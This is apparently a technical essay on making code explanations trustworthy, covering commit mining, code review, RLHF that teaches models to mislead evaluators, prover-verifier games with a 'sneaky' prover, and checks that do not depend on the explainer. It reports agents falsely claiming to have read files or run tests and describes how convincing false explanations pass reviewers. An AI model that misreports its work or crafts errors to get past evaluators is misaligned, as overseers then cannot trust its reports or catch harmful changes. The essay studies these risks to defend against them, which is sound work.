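Project histories contain real mistakes. If a commit changes a function but not its description, the description may be true of one version and false of the other. Both halves of the pair then have the same description, so no one can tell from the wording alone which is true. If a commit corrects only the description, the code stays the same and the sentences differ. Bug fixes are a promising place to look for confusing code, since van de Wetering and colleagues cite a finding that bug-fix commits were 1.25 times as likely as other commits to remove an atom of confusion.

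Errors mined from commits take a lot of work to find, however. Kiecker and colleagues searched through thousands of commits. Someone also has to run the program before and after each change, because a commit labelled as a fix may not change the behaviour that the description covers. Khatib and colleagues suggested taking changes from commits and bug fixes but did not try it.

A sensible approach would be to train mostly on constructed programs and partly on mined errors, and to keep mined errors from different projects for testing. If the reward model does much better on constructed pairs than on the held-out mined ones, it has probably learned to recognize patterns in how the constructed pairs were made.

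### Explanations in code review

Reviewers usually read the description of a change before the code and use it to decide where to spend their time. A false description could make a harmful change look routine, and a selective one could leave out the harmful part even though every sentence in it is true. In either case, a reviewer who would have caught the problem by reading all the code might approve the change.

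Honest errors already make some descriptions misleading, as with the agents' pull requests that understated the scope of a change. Those errors tend to occur where the code is difficult, but someone who wants a change to pass needs only one error, in the place where it matters. A low average error rate is therefore little reassurance.

*CodeCrash* suggests that model reviewers can be misled too, since a judge that reads an explanation beside the code is in much the same position as a model given a false hint about the program's result. It is therefore safer to have the judge predict the program's outputs before it sees the explanation. Human reviewers can do something similar by first looking at a list of differences in behaviour, which a tool produces by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. Changes to permissions, payments or stored data deserve a full reading regardless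 of the description.

### Training that makes errors convincing

An explainer can become misleading without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points, and the share of wrong reading answers they accepted rose by 24.1 points.

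After training, wrong programs more often passed the evaluators' own tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Nobody had asked the model to deceive, but it received the same reward for a correct program as for an incorrect one whose errors the evaluators couldn't find, and the incorrect one was sometimes easier to produce.

Wen and colleagues studied programs rather than explanations, and their result is now two years old. Mahmoud and colleagues later compared a weak and a stronger model judge, and their comparison suggests that the effect depends on the evaluator. Explanations are probably at least as vulnerable to it as programs.

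### Prover-verifier games

One response is to train the evaluator to catch convincing errors. Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed "prover-verifier games" for this in 2021, and *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied them to language models, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A smaller model, the verifier, judged solutions from two provers. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it rated as correct. Between rounds, the verifier was trained on both provers' solutions, labeled by whether they were correct.

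Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People with limited time, who hadn't taken part in the training, became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training for correct answers alone produced a more accurate model, but its solutions were less clear.

Hammond and Adam-Day later generalised these games in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) and included a task in which models check whether programs are correct. No published game appears to have used explanations of programs, but the adaptation is simple. Let $v$ be the verifier's score for an explanation, between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the tests find the explanation true and 0 if they refute it. The rewards could be

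$$R_{\text{helpful}} = y\,v, \qquad R_{\text{sneaky}} = (1-y)\,v$$

Suppose an early verifier scores E1 at 0.9 and E2, which sounds less likely, at 0.6. With a test at `k` = 3, the helpful explainer earns 0.6 for E2 and nothing for E1, while the sneaky one earns 0.9 for E1. The verifier then learns from the labels to score E1 lower, so the sneaky explainer has to find a different error.

Mathematics problems come with answers, but tests of an explanation can miss errors. If the tests cover only `k` = 1 and `k` = 2, then E1 gets $y$ = 1. The helpful explainer earns 0.9 for E1 and 0.6 for E2, so the game rewards the false explanation and teaches the verifier to accept it. A trainer can avoid this by playing the game on programs with few enough inputs to test them all. It is an open question whether the verifier's skill would carry over to larger programs.

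The game also leaves the trainer with a model that has practised writing convincing falsehoods. It should stay inside the training system.

### Checks that don't depend on the explainer

If the explainer may be dishonest, a check is worth little unless someone else controls its parts:

| Check | Holds up if | Depends on good faith if |
|---|---|---|
| Execution trace | The trainer chooses the inputs and records the runs | The explainer chooses which runs to show |
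| Compiled tests | Another model translates the text that people will read | The explainer supplies the tests |
| Mutants | The trainer makes them from the program | The explainer proposes them |
| Round trip | A frozen model from another developer rebuilds the program | The explainer trains with the regenerator |
| Reader's prediction | The trainer draws the inputs after the explanation is final | The explainer knows the inputs |
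| Model judge | The judge's doubts lead to a test | The judge's verdict is the reward |

Tests that arrive with a change call for the same caution. If one agent wrote the code, the tests and the description, all three can share an error, so passing the tests adds little evidence that the description is correct. The explainer's account of its own work is even weaker evidence. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim to have read files they never opened, so a claim such as "I ran all the tests" should count for nothing without a log that the agent can't edit.

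Some evidence is safe to accept from anyone. If a dishonest explainer offers an input that supposedly refutes a claim, the trainer can run the program on that input to check. A formal proof can also be checked without trusting its author, but the trainer still has to check independently that the English claim was translated correctly into the formal statement.

Even independent tests can miss errors. A trainer who plants errors to measure how well the tests catch them has to assume that the explainer's own errors are no harder to catch than the planted ones. That assumption is unjustified if the explainer is trying to mislead.

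To find omissions, a checker needs a list of what the program does, drawn up from the program by someone other than the explainer, because an explanation that leaves things out can pass every test of what it states. Claims about the program's purpose still have to be taken on trust.
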